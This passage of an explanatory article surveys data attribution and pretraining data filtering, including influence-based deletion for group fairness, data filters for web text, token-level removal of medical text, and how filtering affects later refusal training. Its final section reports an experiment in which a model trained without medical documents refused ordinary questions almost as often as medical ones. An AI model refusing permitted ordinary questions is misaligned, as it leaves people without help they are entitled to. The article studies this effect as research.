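The choice of examples can matter a lot. On the sentence dataset, making the groups equal in size lowered average accuracy by seven points and barely improved accuracy in the worst group, while attribution improved both. In the age task, equalising the groups meant deleting 30,000 of 50,000 photographs, whereas deleting about 10,000 by attribution score was enough.

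Jain and colleagues also tried deleting every photograph in the five categories with the lowest average scores, such as young people with grey hair. Many photographs in these categories had labelling errors, such as confusion between platinum-blond and grey hair. Deleting the five categories raised worst-group accuracy to only 68.4%, compared with 75.6% when the researchers chose individual photographs to delete.

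The table may understate the loss in task performance, because it weights every group equally, however rare. In a separate test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of pictures, Jain and colleagues also measured overall accuracy. For cauliflowers, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 63.6% to 79.6%, while overall accuracy fell from 63.97% to 63.70%. They describe the overall effect as insignificant, and the fall may be random variation between runs. But if it is real, the model would lose about 135 more correct answers than it gained on a standard 50,000-image test set, which has only 50 images of cauliflowers.

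*IFFair* (2025) reweights examples to reduce the difference in influence between groups while limiting the loss of performance. Across seven datasets and 12 combinations of fairness and performance measures, it reports a better balance than earlier methods that change the data. *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?* (2025) computes influence separately for each category a classifier predicts and uses the scores to study the Pareto frontier, the set of options where improving one measure means worsening another. In the example with four training examples, the frontier consists of the pairs A and B, B and C, and B and D.

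A language model has many abilities to protect, whereas a classifier has only a few performance measures. A developer could add a constraint for each ability and for any other trust metric that might get worse. Each constraint would require one more dot product per example. An ability that no constraint covers could still decline, and the scores would not show it.

### What filtering costs a language model

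Two 2026 studies measured what language models lose when developers filter their pretraining data. Neither used influence scores, so they show the loss from filtering in general, not how well attribution limits it.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested five common filters that remove low-quality text. They applied the filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a very large collection of web pages, and the filters kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the data many times, and measured the loss on three other collections of text.

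Small models did better with filtered data, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best with no filter if they trained for long enough. Adding twice as much text with its words in random order even improved a 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion tokens of training, perhaps because the scrambled documents still showed which words occur together.

Mohri and colleagues explain the role of model size with a simplified linear model that has to learn several separate tasks. Its rank limits how many it can learn. Suppose learning a useful task would reduce the error by 1 and learning a junk task would reduce it by 9. A rank-1 model learns only the junk task, so filtering out the junk helps, whereas a rank-2 model learns both tasks and the junk does no harm.

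The result matters less to developers today than the paper's title suggests. The researchers project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat one standard filter only at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs, and they expect filtering to remain important while computation is limited. *TBDFiltering* (2026) supports this. Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens did significantly better on eight tasks when the tokens were filtered than when they were sampled at random.

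Removing text for trustworthiness should also harm task performance less than these filters did. The strictest filter left only 14 million of the 670 million tokens, so training repeated the same text far more often. Leaving IF-Guide's selected tokens out of the loss, for example, did not measurably harm fluency.

These results concern text prediction and common question-answering benchmarks, so they don't show that unfiltered models are trustworthy. A large model trained on toxic pages may get no worse at predicting ordinary pages but still write toxic text. Mohri and colleagues expect text that gives wrong answers to harm models of any size, because a model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. They found little such text in a small check of Common Crawl, where documents supporting the correct answer to test questions were at least ten times as common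 as documents contradicting it.

Rathi and Radford tested a narrower filter, aimed at medical text. They report that a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with their strongest token filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent reduction in computation was only about 30 times.

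Token filtering slightly lowered the model's scores on biology questions, the subject nearest the removed content, but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. A developer who filters for a trust metric should therefore test the model on material close to what was removed. A model trained on data filtered for toxic text, for example, might do worse on novels with angry dialogue or discussions of racism, and a general test of fluency could miss this.

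### Effects on later safety training

Filtering can also cause problems that appear only after pretraining. Rathi and Radford cite several earlier studies, including *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, in which models that had seen less toxic text were harder to train to respond well to toxic requests. A model that has rarely seen toxic text may be worse at recognising it, and a model must recognise a toxic request before refusing it.

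Rathi and Radford's own experiment gave a different result. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds, with three random seeds.

- When they had replaced medical tokens with a placeholder during pretraining, the model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions.
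- When they had left the medical tokens readable but out of the loss, the model refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.
- When they had removed whole medical documents, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

They argue that these findings are consistent with the earlier ones because medicine and toxicity pose different problems. A model that has never learned medical terms can refuse when a prompt contains unfamiliar words, but toxic text consists largely of ordinary words in harmful combinations, so unfamiliar words are a poor sign of toxicity. In a further test that fits this explanation, their filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text about as well as the unfiltered model, but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, since both subjects were unfamiliar.

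If this is right, removing toxic text is more likely to interfere with later safety training than removing a specialised subject is. Measuring toxicity straight after pretraining would miss this interference, so a developer should also compare the filtered and unfiltered models after both have had the same safety training.
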